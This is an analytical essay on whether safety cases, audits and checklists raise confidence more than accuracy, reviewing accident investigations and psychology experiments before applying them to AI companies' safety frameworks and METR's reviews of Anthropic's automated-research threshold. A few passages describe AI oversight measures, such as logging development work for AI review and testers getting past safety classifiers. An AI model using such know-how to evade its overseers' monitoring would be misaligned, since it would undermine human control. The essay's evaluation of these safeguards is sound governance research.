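The people who wrote, reviewed and accepted the Nimrod's safety case were confident in the aircraft before the safety case existed. According to Human Factors 101's *Success, complacency and failure* (2016), they assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case became a paperwork exercise that documented this belief instead of testing it. *Normalisation of deviance* (2016), also from Human Factors 101, describes how people came to regard fuel leaks as inevitable, and compares this with attitudes at NASA before the loss of the shuttle Columbia.

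The safety case failed most clearly in not lowering anyone's confidence, even though it gave readers good reason to doubt that the aircraft was safe. It showed that most of the hazards were open or unclassified. The analysis therefore provided some useful evidence, but the people relying on it were reassured because somebody had done it. Haddon-Cave thought the handover had given the project team and QinetiQ a false sense of security. No one recorded how likely they thought a fire was before and after the safety case, so we can't tell how much confidence it added.

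### Audits and written plans

Safety plans can have a similar effect in everyday work. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, use the term "enabling device" for a document that allows work to begin. For example, a builder might be allowed to start work once the client accepts a plan for working at height, whether or not anyone has fitted a guardrail. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that writing an assumption down can make it seem more real, and that people may end up managing the document instead of the hazard. The paper is theoretical, so it explains how a plan could create false confidence but doesn't measure how often that happens.

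In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) analysed 44 reports on major accidents. They looked for passages in which investigators described what an audit could have done but didn't, and found nine kinds of failure. In some audits, the auditors misjudged how serious a threat was, or did not deal properly with a known problem that was getting worse. Other audits caused confusion about their purpose, or concentrated on paperwork instead of operations. The kind of failure closest to probative blindness is what they call "failing silently", in which auditors miss a threat while praising the site's performance.

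After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, an independent panel similarly found that BP's audits of its American refineries had focused mainly on legal compliance and on whether the required management systems were in place. An auditor can confirm that a refinery has a system for inspecting pipes without learning whether the pipes are sound.

Hutchinson has also studied what audits lead to when there has been no accident. *Audit masquerade*, which he wrote with colleagues, examines 327 corrective actions that followed audits. He discussed the results on The Safety of Work, a podcast that Rae hosts with David Provan. The episode reported only a weak connection between audits and physical safety improvements. When asked whether audits improve the safety of work, Hutchinson answered, "Possibly, but it depends." His caution is reasonable, because a list of corrective actions leaves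 out whatever managers fixed before the auditors arrived. The list also can't show whether the managers felt safer afterwards.

People who work with audits tend to think well of them. *Internal auditing of process safety*, a page from the safety consultancy Risktec, describes a survey in which most practitioners believed that audits uncover major hazards that a site did not know about. Only about 30% agreed that a major accident after an audit would mean that the audit had failed. The others' view is reasonable, since an accident can follow a good audit by bad luck. But if neither a clean record nor a major accident is evidence of an audit's quality, practitioners have very little basis for their confidence in audits.

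Some audits find the danger, but nobody acts on them. *Why safety audits fail*, an article in the trade publication HSM, gives the example of Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform where an explosion killed 167 people in 1988. Five years earlier, an audit had recommended leaving the platform's fire pumps on automatic except when divers were working near the intakes. On the night of the explosion the pumps were on manual, and the crew could not reach the controls. The article also describes an audit of New Jersey Transit that called for emergency tools and working fire extinguishers on trains. These were still missing when a train crashed in 2016. They might have helped passengers after the crash, but would hardly have prevented it.

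Gyenes, writing for chemical engineers, compares two accidents. Before one, studies had reported problems to management, which did nothing. Before the other, the company's own auditors and an outside team had both missed flaws in how the plant identified hazards. Only the second is a case of probative blindness. In the first, the studies gave managers good reason to worry, and a better analysis would have helped only if it had persuaded them to act.

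### What accident reports can show

The 44 accident reports that Hutchinson and colleagues studied can show how audits fail, but not how often, because accident reports cover only the plants where something went wrong. For example, if 100 of 1,000 plants have a defect that will eventually cause an explosion, and auditors visit every plant and get 90 of the defects fixed, the other ten plants will explode. A researcher who reads those ten accident reports will find that an audit failed in every case, although auditors caught 90% of the defects.

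Hindsight can also make a warning look clearer than it was. An investigator who knows that a duct started a fire can pick the relevant line out of a long list of hazards, but the engineer who read the list beforehand had to decide which lines mattered. To judge her decision fairly, we would need to know how many equally alarming lines described hazards that never led to an accident, and investigators have little reason to look for those.

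Hindsight can also make an explanation look more complete than it is. Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Challenger* describes how "pressure to launch" became the convenient and accepted explanation for the loss of Challenger. Managers may have knowingly gambled with safety, which would be bad conduct, or sincerely but wrongly believed the shuttle was safe, which would be misplaced confidence. It is hard to tell which afterwards, especially when those involved have reputations to protect.

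Investigators may also lack basic facts. Holloway and Johnson's *Reducing Our Ignorance* gives the example of an Air France airliner that crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. Investigators would almost certainly not have found the causes without its flight recorders, which lay on the seabed until 2011. Software often leaves no such record. It is even harder to establish what the people who approved a system believed, unless somebody wrote it down at the time.

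Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, go further, calling accidents the "most interesting and least useful" things for safety researchers to study. They would rather observe ordinary work. Rae also worked on the study of 44 accident reports, so he evidently sees some use for them, and the manifesto allows accident research in the early stages of building a theory. Nimrod is useful in that way because it shows that a fatal hazard can remain even after the people writing the safety case have listed it. But one example cannot show whether safety cases usually make beliefs more or less accurate.

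### Safety cases without trials

Better evidence would come from experiments in which engineers read safety arguments, some of them flawed, and say how safe they think each system is. Controlled studies of this kind are scarce. Rae and colleagues describe two decades of academic work on safety cases, with many refinements and "a near-total absence of evaluation". They found little or no research on whether safety cases make systems safer, even though regulators in aviation, rail, nuclear power and other industries rely on them or something similar. A 2016 review, co-written by some of the field's founders, also called for research on whether safety cases work.

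Part of the difficulty is that companies rarely share safety cases with anyone they don't have to, as a speaker points out in The Safety of Work's *Are safety cases an impending crisis?*. Holloway and Johnson say that firms have legal and business reasons to keep secret exactly how they meet safety standards.

Without credible evidence that a safety procedure works, experts disagree about what completing it proves. Holloway and Johnson asked how much confidence we should have in software because it meets a given safety standard. For any particular standard, they write, one can probably find respected experts who would answer "None at all" and others who would answer "Beyond a reasonable doubt". At least one group must be badly wrong. Holloway and Johnson would like standards to be written only after credible evidence supports them, and new methods to be tested in realistic experiments before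 they are widely used.

Defenders of formal safety management can point to hazards that analysis found in advance. Before the Reactor Safety Study, for example, regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The study concluded that small leaks and human error contributed much more to the risk than people had assumed. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, which had the same effect as a small leak, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. The study understated the uncertainty in its numbers, but it had identified the right kind of accident. This fits Rae and Alexander's suggestion that analysts should use expert judgement to describe risks more than to measure them.

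Defenders also cite the record of whole industries. In HSSIB's *Culture follows structure*, England's health service safety investigators credit formal safety management with "transformative reductions in harm" in aviation, nuclear power and rail. They stress that regulators made it compulsory, and that its checks should reveal real risks instead of producing "comforting dashboards". Critics who collect failed audits cannot rebut this record, because their sample leaves out the accidents that a procedure prevents.

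But the record doesn't show which procedure improved safety. While airlines adopted safety management systems, they also got more reliable engines, better navigation and better simulator training. Even if formal safety management prevented many accidents, it could have done so by making engineers fix problems, without making their estimates of the remaining risk more accurate. When Scotland introduced its surgical checklist, Ramsay and colleagues could at least compare surgical patients with other patients in the same hospitals, but a nuclear regulator that requires a safety case from every plant has no such comparison group.

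## Why would a procedure raise confidence, and when does accuracy rise with it?

Psychologists can set up comparison groups in a laboratory, which a nuclear regulator lacks. They have proposed several reasons why working through a procedure might make people more confident without making them more accurate. Most of their experiments used lotteries, sports results or quiz questions, so they show that a cause can have an effect, but not how strong that effect is in an audit or a design review.

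### Involvement and the illusion of control

In skilled work, more effort usually brings better results. Langer (1975) argued in *The Illusion of Control* that people expect the same in games of pure chance when those games have features of skilled work. She named four such features: competition, choice, familiarity and involvement. She defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success that is higher than the objective odds warrant.

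Her best-known evidence came from lottery experiments. In one, some people chose their ticket and others took the one they were handed. When the experimenter later asked what they would sell it for, the choosers named prices nearly 4.5 times as high (Wohl and Enzle, 2002, *The Deployment of Personal Luck*). In another, some participants received their lottery number bit by bit over several days and others received it all at once. On the day of the draw, they could swap their ticket for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. In the drawn-out group, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others (Clark and Wohl, 2021).

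A reviewer who fills in a long form, like the people who got their number bit by bit, has spent more time on the judgement, whether or not the time improved it. *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control* (Kahai, Solieri and Felo, 1998) tested involvement with a computer model for making decisions. People expected more success when they took an active part in building the model and entering the data, but these differences in expectation were unrelated to how well they decided. People with higher expectations were also less inclined to think further before the final decision. If safety reviewers react the same way, a laborious procedure could reduce the thinking that its designers hoped to encourage.

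### Seventeen experiments on choice

In *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) tested choice, one of Langer's four features, in 17 experiments with 10,825 people. They found that choosing a ticket rarely makes people feel more likely to win, although they had expected to confirm that it does.

They had two objections to the original lottery studies. People who picked a ticket with a favourite football player on it may have liked that ticket more, and people who gave up a ticket they had chosen may have expected to regret it if that ticket won. Either reason would make people reluctant to give up their ticket, even if they thought it was no more likely to win than any other.

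In the first nine experiments, people who chose their own lottery numbers or chocolates were no more hopeful than people who got theirs at random. The tenth tested whether the measure was too crude to detect a difference. Participants could bet part of a 50-cent bonus on a number. When all the numbers had the same odds, those who chose their number and those who didn't both bet an average of 18 cents. When some numbers had better odds, those who chose bet 25 cents and the others bet 20, so the measure could detect the effect of real control.

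In four later experiments, people who chose gave slightly higher probabilities. With three identical boxes, one of which held a prize, they gave their own box a 36% chance on average, compared with 32% among people who had no choice. But this gap can arise even if choosing changes nobody's mind. Suppose some people believe from the start that the middle box is lucky. If they can choose, they all take it and rate it highly, but if a computer assigns the boxes, only a third of them get it. In the last two experiments, 33% and 26% of the people asked beforehand thought the boxes had unequal chances. Choosing a box did not raise the probability that people gave to their favourite.

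According to the blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), Kühberger and colleagues reported in 1995 that four attempts to replicate Langer's work on choice and a related study all failed. Chodzynska (2020) repeated one of Langer's experiments on familiarity and did not find its effect either. Telling people the odds reduced their illusion of control but did not remove it.

These results make it hard to argue that people trust a procedure merely because it lets them choose. They also weaken the label that Davis and Kottemann put on their what-if experiments. Still, nearly everyone in the first experiment thought the model had helped, which needs some explanation. Involvement remains a possible explanation because Klusowski and colleagues did not test it, but the evidence for it is thin. The results do not affect the explanations based on information, reasons and discussion,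 since none of them requires people to believe that they control anything.

The lucky-box argument also applies to research on procedures. If only people who already trust checklists adopt one, its users will be more confident than other people even if the checklist made no one more confident. Researchers can rule this out by assigning the checklist at random, but not by surveying satisfied users.

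### Imagining the outcomes

A what-if model shows its user many possible results, some of them good. *Overconfidence in What-if Analysis* (Davis, Kottemann and colleagues, 1996) suggests that this makes success easier to imagine, and people tend to think an event is more likely when they can easily picture it.

They proposed an experiment to separate the effect of ease of imagining from that of involvement. Everyone would see the same ten sets of business decisions. Some participants would type them into a computer model and others would only read them, and some in each group would also see the model's projected results. If involvement raises confidence, those who type should be surer even when they see no results. If ease of imagining raises it, those who see results should be surer even when they type nothing. The paper only describes the plan and has no findings. One weakness of the plan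 is that the questionnaire covered confidence but not the quality of the decisions, although projected results are real information and may give people good reason to be surer.

In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) tested what happens when people go through all the possible outcomes. Participants predicted, for example, how many points a basketball team would score. Some then spread 100% probability across nine bands that covered every possible score. Other psychologists had recommended this exercise to reduce overconfidence, because it makes people consider that they may be wrong.

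Across ten experiments, the exercise usually made people more confident. In the two on basketball, it raised the chance people gave themselves of being within five points of the true score by about 5 percentage points. In the first basketball experiment, people made their predictions before the exercise, so it could not have improved them. Participants in every experiment were overconfident to begin with. In one on American football, they gave themselves a 60% chance of being close and were close 38% of the time.

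People who only marked which bands were possible did not become more confident. Hu and Simmons therefore think confidence rose because people assigned probabilities to the bands. Most participants put more than half of the probability on the three bands nearest their own prediction, and seeing those numbers may have persuaded them that their prediction was right. The effect was small and did not appear in one experiment. The participants were members of the public recruited online, so experts may react differently.

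Earlier researchers had reached the opposite conclusion because they measured confidence by the width of people's ranges. Hu and Simmons also found wider ranges after the exercise in most of their comparisons. But over 60% of the people who first marked which bands were possible then assigned some probability to bands they had not marked, apparently because the form invited it. A form with a box for every outcome can therefore make people's answers look more cautious even as they become more confident.

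### More information

Most structured procedures make people look at more information than they otherwise would. In three experiments, people judged the same cases repeatedly as they learned more about them. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* (Plous, 1993) describes the earliest, by Stuart Oskamp in 1965. Eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and six undergraduates read a patient's case history in four instalments and answered the same multiple-choice questions about him after each one. *Additional information* (Collins) summarises a 1973 study in which Paul Slovic asked horse-racing experts to pick winners with 5, 10, 20 and then 40 facts about each race. In *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) gave college football experts between 6 and 30 statistics about each pair of teams, without naming the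 teams. The football figures below come from The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011).

| | Share right, with least and most information | Mean confidence, with least and most information |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's case history | 26%, then 28% | 33%, then 53% |
| Horse races | 17%, then 17% | 19%, then over 30% |
| Football games | 63%, then 67% | 68%, then 79% |

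The racing experts were well calibrated with five facts but overconfident by at least 13 points with 40 facts. They had asked for the facts they considered most useful first, yet their confidence kept rising as the less useful ones came in. Some of the rise in confidence in all three experiments may come from judging the same case several times, which could make people more confident even without new facts.

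Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for how poorly they use extra information. But even someone who used every item perfectly would gain little from a long list if the items overlapped. Suppose each of *k* items has a correlation *r* with the outcome, and any two items have a correlation *s* with each other. The average of the items then has this correlation with the outcome:

*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*s*))

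If *r* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.5, one item gives 0.30, five give 0.39 and twenty give 0.41. No number of items can raise the result above 0.42. By the rough conversion used earlier for job interviews, someone trying to choose the better of two candidates would be right 60% of the time with one item, 63% with five and 64% with twenty. A reviewer who has gone through twenty items may feel four times as well informed as one who has gone through five, but she is only slightly more likely to be right.

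If having more information causes overconfidence, lengthening a checklist should increase overconfidence when the new items mostly repeat the old ones. But if the items are uncorrelated with each other (*s* = 0) and each correlates 0.2 with the outcome (*r* = 0.2), the checklist's combined correlation with the outcome rises from 0.45 with five items to 0.89 with twenty.

### Reasons for an answer already chosen

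Templates often ask people to justify a conclusion. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, examined how this affects confidence. They asked 200 people two-choice general-knowledge questions. Participants first answered 30 questions in the ordinary way. For the next 30, before saying how sure they were, one group wrote a reason for their answer, another wrote a reason against it, and a third wrote one of each.

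In an experiment by Koriat and colleagues, writing a reason against their own answer improved people's calibration, by slightly lowering their confidence and slightly raising their accuracy. Writing a reason in favour had no effect, and writing one of each produced a small improvement that could be due to chance. The researchers infer that people think of supporting reasons anyway, so asking for one adds nothing.

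Another of their experiments supports this. The 68 participants listed every reason they could think of for and against both answers and rated the strength of each. Their calibration improved markedly, but they still seemed to base their confidence mainly on the evidence for the answer they chose. Confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the leading reason for that answer, and at almost exactly zero with the strength of the leading reason against it.

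One-sided reasoning can explain why people are overconfident before they use any procedure, but it is a weaker explanation of why procedures raise confidence. The group that wrote supporting reasons did not become surer, so a template that asks only for justification may leave existing overconfidence in place rather than add to it. This may have happened with the Nimrod safety case, since the people who prepared it were confident in the aircraft before they began.

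### Explaining it to other people

Justifying a choice to somebody else may have a stronger effect. *Interaction with others increases decision confidence* (Heath and Gonzalez, 1995) reports three studies in which people became more overconfident in their knowledge after interacting with others. The best-fitting explanation was "rationale construction", in which people convince themselves by having to explain their choices. The evidence was against the idea that people grow surer in a discussion because they learn things from each other.

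That is hard to reconcile with Koriat's finding that giving a supporting reason had no effect. The audience may explain the difference, since someone explaining a choice to a colleague needs a coherent story, while someone writing for a researcher can jot down a single fact. This is a guess, but it would suggest that presenting a safety argument at a meeting raises confidence more than filling in the template does.

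Discussion can also improve accuracy. Minson and colleagues (2011) found that pairs who discussed a numerical estimate were more accurate than individuals, and gained more than pairs who only exchanged numbers. However, discussion did not help long-term dance partners estimate the scores for their own performances, which both partners tended to be too optimistic about. Koriat (2015) similarly found that discussing general-knowledge and visual questions in pairs improved accuracy on questions that most people get right and reduced it on those that most people get wrong.

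A review meeting should therefore help when the reviewers make different mistakes and hurt when they make the same one. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* describes research in which pairs grew overconfident and gave too little weight to outside estimates. The pairs were more accurate at first, but their lead disappeared once everyone had a chance to revise. They would have been significantly more accurate if they had yielded to the outside estimates.

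### Procedures as a source of legitimacy

All these causes act on people who use a procedure or discuss it, so they don't explain why a minister or an insurer would be reassured by a form that somebody else filled in. Sociologists have offered an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone's private judgement.

In a 1977 article, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because society regards them as the proper way to do things. A hospital or school with the expected committees and written policies looks responsible, which helps it attract money, staff and public support whether or not the policies make it work better. Following the policies to the letter might get in the way of the work, so organisations often let practice differ from policy and avoid inspecting it closely. Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly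 check an organisation's own systems of control instead of the work those systems are meant to control. An audit can then reassure outsiders while giving them little information about the work.

If this is right, organisations will adopt procedures that regulators and competitors expect, even without evidence that the procedures work. Outsiders will also be more reassured than the people doing the work. The audits at BP's refineries, which concentrated on whether management systems were in place, fit Power's description. But both works are theories supported by examples, and neither measures outsiders' confidence or compares it with actual safety. A procedure can also be both respectable and effective, as sponge counts presumably are.

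The argument also makes official statements hard to interpret. Plous notes that NASA's estimate of the shuttle's risk amounts to one accident in 300 years of daily launches. He asks whether NASA was "genuinely overconfident" or needed to appear confident. If its managers privately thought the risk was higher, psychological experiments on overconfidence would not explain the estimate, but anyone who believed it would still have been misled.

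An organisation that gains standing from a procedure also has little incentive to find out whether it works, so it may not collect the outcome data people need to bring their confidence into line with their accuracy.

### Feedback on outcomes

A reviewer who soon learns which of her verdicts were wrong can correct both her judgement and her confidence. Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, tested this with 125 Dutch medical interns, of whom 116 finished. Each diagnosed 20 chest X-rays by choosing from five options, such as a collapsed lung or a tumour. After each X-ray, some interns learned only whether they were right, others saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation, and the rest got no feedback. All then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback. The table shows the results for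 the new X-rays, with confidence ratings multiplied by ten and treated as percentages.

| | Share right | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 49% | 57 | 8 points |
| Told whether they were right | 65% | 64 | −1 point |
| Told the answer and the reason | 68% | 64 | −4 points |

Feedback raised the interns' accuracy by 16 to 19 points and their confidence by about 6, whereas critics fear that structured procedures raise confidence more than accuracy. Confidence also became a slightly better guide to which interns were accurate. It accounted for 5% of the differences in their accuracy without feedback, 12% when they learned only whether they were right, and 19% when they also got explanations. On the difficult X-rays, it accounted for almost none of the differences in any group, but there were only two such X-rays. The test came straight after the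 practice, so it does not show whether the benefit lasted.

Residents training to be family doctors benefited much less from feedback. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) tested 69 residents on 12 written cases, and about half of them saw the correct diagnosis after each case. Accuracy was 43% with feedback and 42% without. Overconfidence was somewhat lower with feedback, but the difference could be due to chance.

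Feedback seems to have made these residents more cautious about both correct and wrong diagnoses. On a scale from 1 to 9, their average confidence in wrong diagnoses was 5.1, compared with 5.3 among residents without feedback. In correct diagnoses it was 5.9, compared with 6.5. The gap between the two was smaller with feedback, so confidence was, if anything, a poorer guide to which diagnoses needed a second look.

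Kuhn and colleagues suggest that hard cases made the residents aware of their mistakes and led them to doubt correct answers too. Another possible explanation is the choice of cases. The interns saw each of five diagnoses four times during practice, so what they learned from one X-ray could help with a later one. The residents saw 12 different conditions, including scarlet fever and multiple sclerosis, so learning that they had missed one did little to help them with the next.

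Other research also suggests that the benefits of feedback don't transfer well to other tasks. Koriat and colleagues describe a training programme in which people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and saw after each one how well calibrated they were. Nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it did not carry over to questions with different content. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice found that less than half an hour of training modestly reduced overconfidence among students forecasting football games and made their forecasts more accurate. But feedback did not reduce overconfidence among Sieck and Arkes's students.

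### Contrary evidence that persuades

Koriat's results suggest that a procedure should make people look for reasons they might be wrong. But Sieck and Arkes report that later researchers have had trouble repeating those results, and Hu and Simmons may have found out why. In two exploratory studies, they asked people whose confidence had changed after the probability exercise why it had changed. Most of those who became more confident said the exercise had shown them how unlikely the alternatives were or how likely their own prediction was. Many who became less confident said it had made them think of outcomes they had not considered.

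A box labelled "reasons this could be wrong" may therefore backfire if the person fills it with weak objections. Koriat and colleagues noticed that when people had to give one reason on each side, the opposing reason often merely qualified the supporting one. Real objections were also hard to find, and 11 of the 66 people who were asked only for opposing reasons wrote mostly or only supporting ones. Asking somebody who doubts the conclusion to write the objections might help, but these experiments did not test that.

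### Useful items and fixed rules

Some information makes judgement worse. Hall and colleagues (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked people to predict basketball games from statistics. Those who also knew the teams' names were more confident and less accurate. In an experiment with real bets, fans earned less money when they knew the names, but still believed the names had helped.

Even relevant questions can make a judgment less accurate. The dissertation *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* found that people who predicted details of a game before predicting the winner gave less weight to the best predictors of who would win, probably because the details were fresh in their minds. A rubric that opens with ten minor questions could have the same effect on the overall verdict.

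Designers could avoid both problems by keeping only items that have predicted outcomes in the past. Accuracy should then rise as people answer them, and fewer useless items would add to people's confidence. The experiments on useless information support the claim that useless items add confidence. The claim about accuracy is an inference, because none of the experiments compared a checklist of proven items with one of unproven items.

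A fixed rule for combining the items would help too. In mechanical combination, a formula turns the separate scores into a total, so the assessor cannot give extra weight to items that fit her first impression. Statistical formulas and structured interviews both have a good record on accuracy. A formula's past results can also determine how confident to be. If 70% of past candidates with a given score did well in the job, an employer can be 70% sure that the next candidate with that score will do well, however strongly anybody feels about her.

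That works only if somebody has checked the scores against outcomes. ACH and risk matrices also combine ratings by a fixed rule, but without such a check, the totals don't show how confident anyone should be. People must also be willing to follow the formula, and overconfidence makes them less willing, as Ruscio (2000) warns about clinicians.

None of these experiments combined all the conditions in one procedure or tested them in a real audit or safety review. The table shows how far each condition has been tested.

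| Condition | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Users get prompt feedback on outcomes | Accuracy rose more than confidence among Staal and colleagues' interns; no clear gain among Kuhn and colleagues' residents | Tested, with mixed results |
| New cases resemble the ones that gave the feedback | The interns' diagnoses recurred and the residents' did not; gains from calibration training did not carry over to new content | Mostly inferred |
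| Users look for contrary evidence | Opposing reasons improved calibration for Koriat and colleagues; going through every outcome raised confidence for Hu and Simmons | Tested, with mixed results |
| Items have proven predictive value | Team names raised confidence and lowered accuracy for Hall and colleagues | Harm from useless items tested; benefit of selecting proven ones inferred |
| A fixed rule, checked against outcomes, combines the scores | Formulas and structured interviews predict better than unaided judgement | Tested for accuracy; effect on users' confidence mostly inferred |

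## What does the evidence predict for the safety frameworks of AI companies?

A frontier safety framework combines several structured procedures. Staff test a model, write up the risks, take criticism from colleagues and send the result to executives, who decide whether to go ahead. Researchers in medicine, intelligence and management have tested such procedures one at a time, mostly on individuals. Their results suggest how a whole framework might affect confidence and accuracy, but are not conclusive.

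### From threshold to sign-off

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, starts from thresholds, which are levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. One covers AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic sees or expects AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they did without much help from AI, and automation plausibly explains much of the speedup. Twice as fast means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better algorithms would multiply a model's effective training by 81 in a year, instead of the usual 9.

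Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a risk report on what its models can do and how much risk remains after safeguards. For the chemical and biological weapons threshold, the safeguards include classifiers, programs that block dangerous exchanges. For the automated research threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble.

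Colleagues criticise the draft report, and then the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" decide whether it is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Those two bodies must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' AI would pose anyway.

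Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI describes how it assessed a coming model, Astra. After a few days of test results and advice from experts, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the higher of its two levels. Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels" and early-warning tests meant to show when a model is approaching one. Under the 2025 version, the company also reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached such a level.

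Safety frameworks began as voluntary policies, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) now requires large developers to publish one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act among the other laws that build on these frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

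All three companies leave a lot to judgement. The table shows where it enters in Anthropic's policy.

| Step | What people have to judge | Does anyone score it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | What the earlier rate of progress was, and whether automation explains a speed-up | No |
| Assessment | What the tests and other evidence add up to, such as "low" risk | Outside reviewers may criticise the reasoning, but nobody has to compare ratings with outcomes |
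| Safeguards | How hard they are to get round | Partly, because attackers and paid testers find some of the failures |
| Sign-off | Whether the assessment is adequate and the benefits justify the risk | Later reports must revisit some decisions in the light of new information, but without a score |

Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year that covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that every risk report came out on time without checking whether the reports' ratings were right.

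The ratings would be hard to score anyway, because a Brier score requires a numerical probability and the ratings are phrases such as "very low". In February, Anthropic (2026) admitted that showing a model had not reached an earlier version of its research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### Three predictions

If frameworks work like the procedures in other fields, three things should happen:

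1. Readers will lower their risk estimates on learning that a framework exists, whatever it contains.
2. Staff will become surer of their risk estimates without scoring better.
3. Both effects will be strongest where outcomes are rare or slow to appear.

The prediction about readers has the weakest support, because it comes mostly from sociologists' theories about why organisations adopt respectable procedures. Readers who trust a company more because it has a framework may also be partly right. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that 80% of the careful ones and 30% of the careless ones would publish a framework voluntarily. A reader who learns that a company has published one should raise the chance that it is careful from 50% to 73%. Once the law makes every developer publish a framework, having one no longer helps readers tell careful companies from careless ones, though the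 law may make all of them safer. The prediction is wrong if readers respond only to what a company has committed to.

The prediction about staff has better evidence. Medical students became more confident when they had a list of diagnoses, even when the right one was missing from it, and racing experts became more confident as they read more facts that did not help them. A risk report of nearly 200 pages gives its writers plenty of both kinds of material. However, students who could consult a statistical formula became more accurate and no more confident, and premortems lower confidence. Anthropic's internal criticism might work like a premortem if colleagues feel free to object. The prediction is more likely true than not, but it could well be wrong.

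The third prediction, based on the mixed results of the feedback experiments, is that staff should judge some risks better than others under the same framework. People who build classifiers learn that they were wrong whenever somebody gets past one. Anthropic plans to make its own testers better at getting past them than the outsiders it pays to find flaws, and it can check this by counting successes. But people who estimate the chance that a model will help somebody design a new pathogen may never find out whether they were right.

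### Anthropic's risk reports

The events of 2026 allow only a rough test of these predictions. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests frontier models, twice reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about automated research. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophe from such research as very low. METR (2026) agreed with the rating because of other evidence, including its own tests, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff's experience with the model, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". Its rating was therefore probably right, but it had claimed more than its published evidence could support.

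The August report caused a bigger dispute. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

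In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR judged that the report had understated the acceleration. It calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, this would multiply effective training by about 76 in a year, compared with 81 at the threshold.

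Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

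Anthropic's staff had written down their doubts in the private report, which suggests that this was not a case of outsiders correcting overconfident staff. The company left those doubts out of its public statement about the factor of 2, so readers could end up more confident in the estimate than the people who made it. Nobody asked readers how confident they were, so the episode does not show that this happened. It also does not show that a framework's existence alone would have reassured them.

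The November announcement also did not prove the August estimate wrong. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is very uncertain. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. On an index that combines many benchmarks, they estimated a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A rough calculation from that estimate gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If Anthropic had published a probability in August, readers would at least have known how close it thought it was.

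A few people had recorded estimates before METR published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that Anthropic had put it at 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic came closer than Greenblatt. That counts a little against the idea that frameworks keep people from seeing risk, but Anthropic also had private data and may have made its estimate later than Greenblatt.

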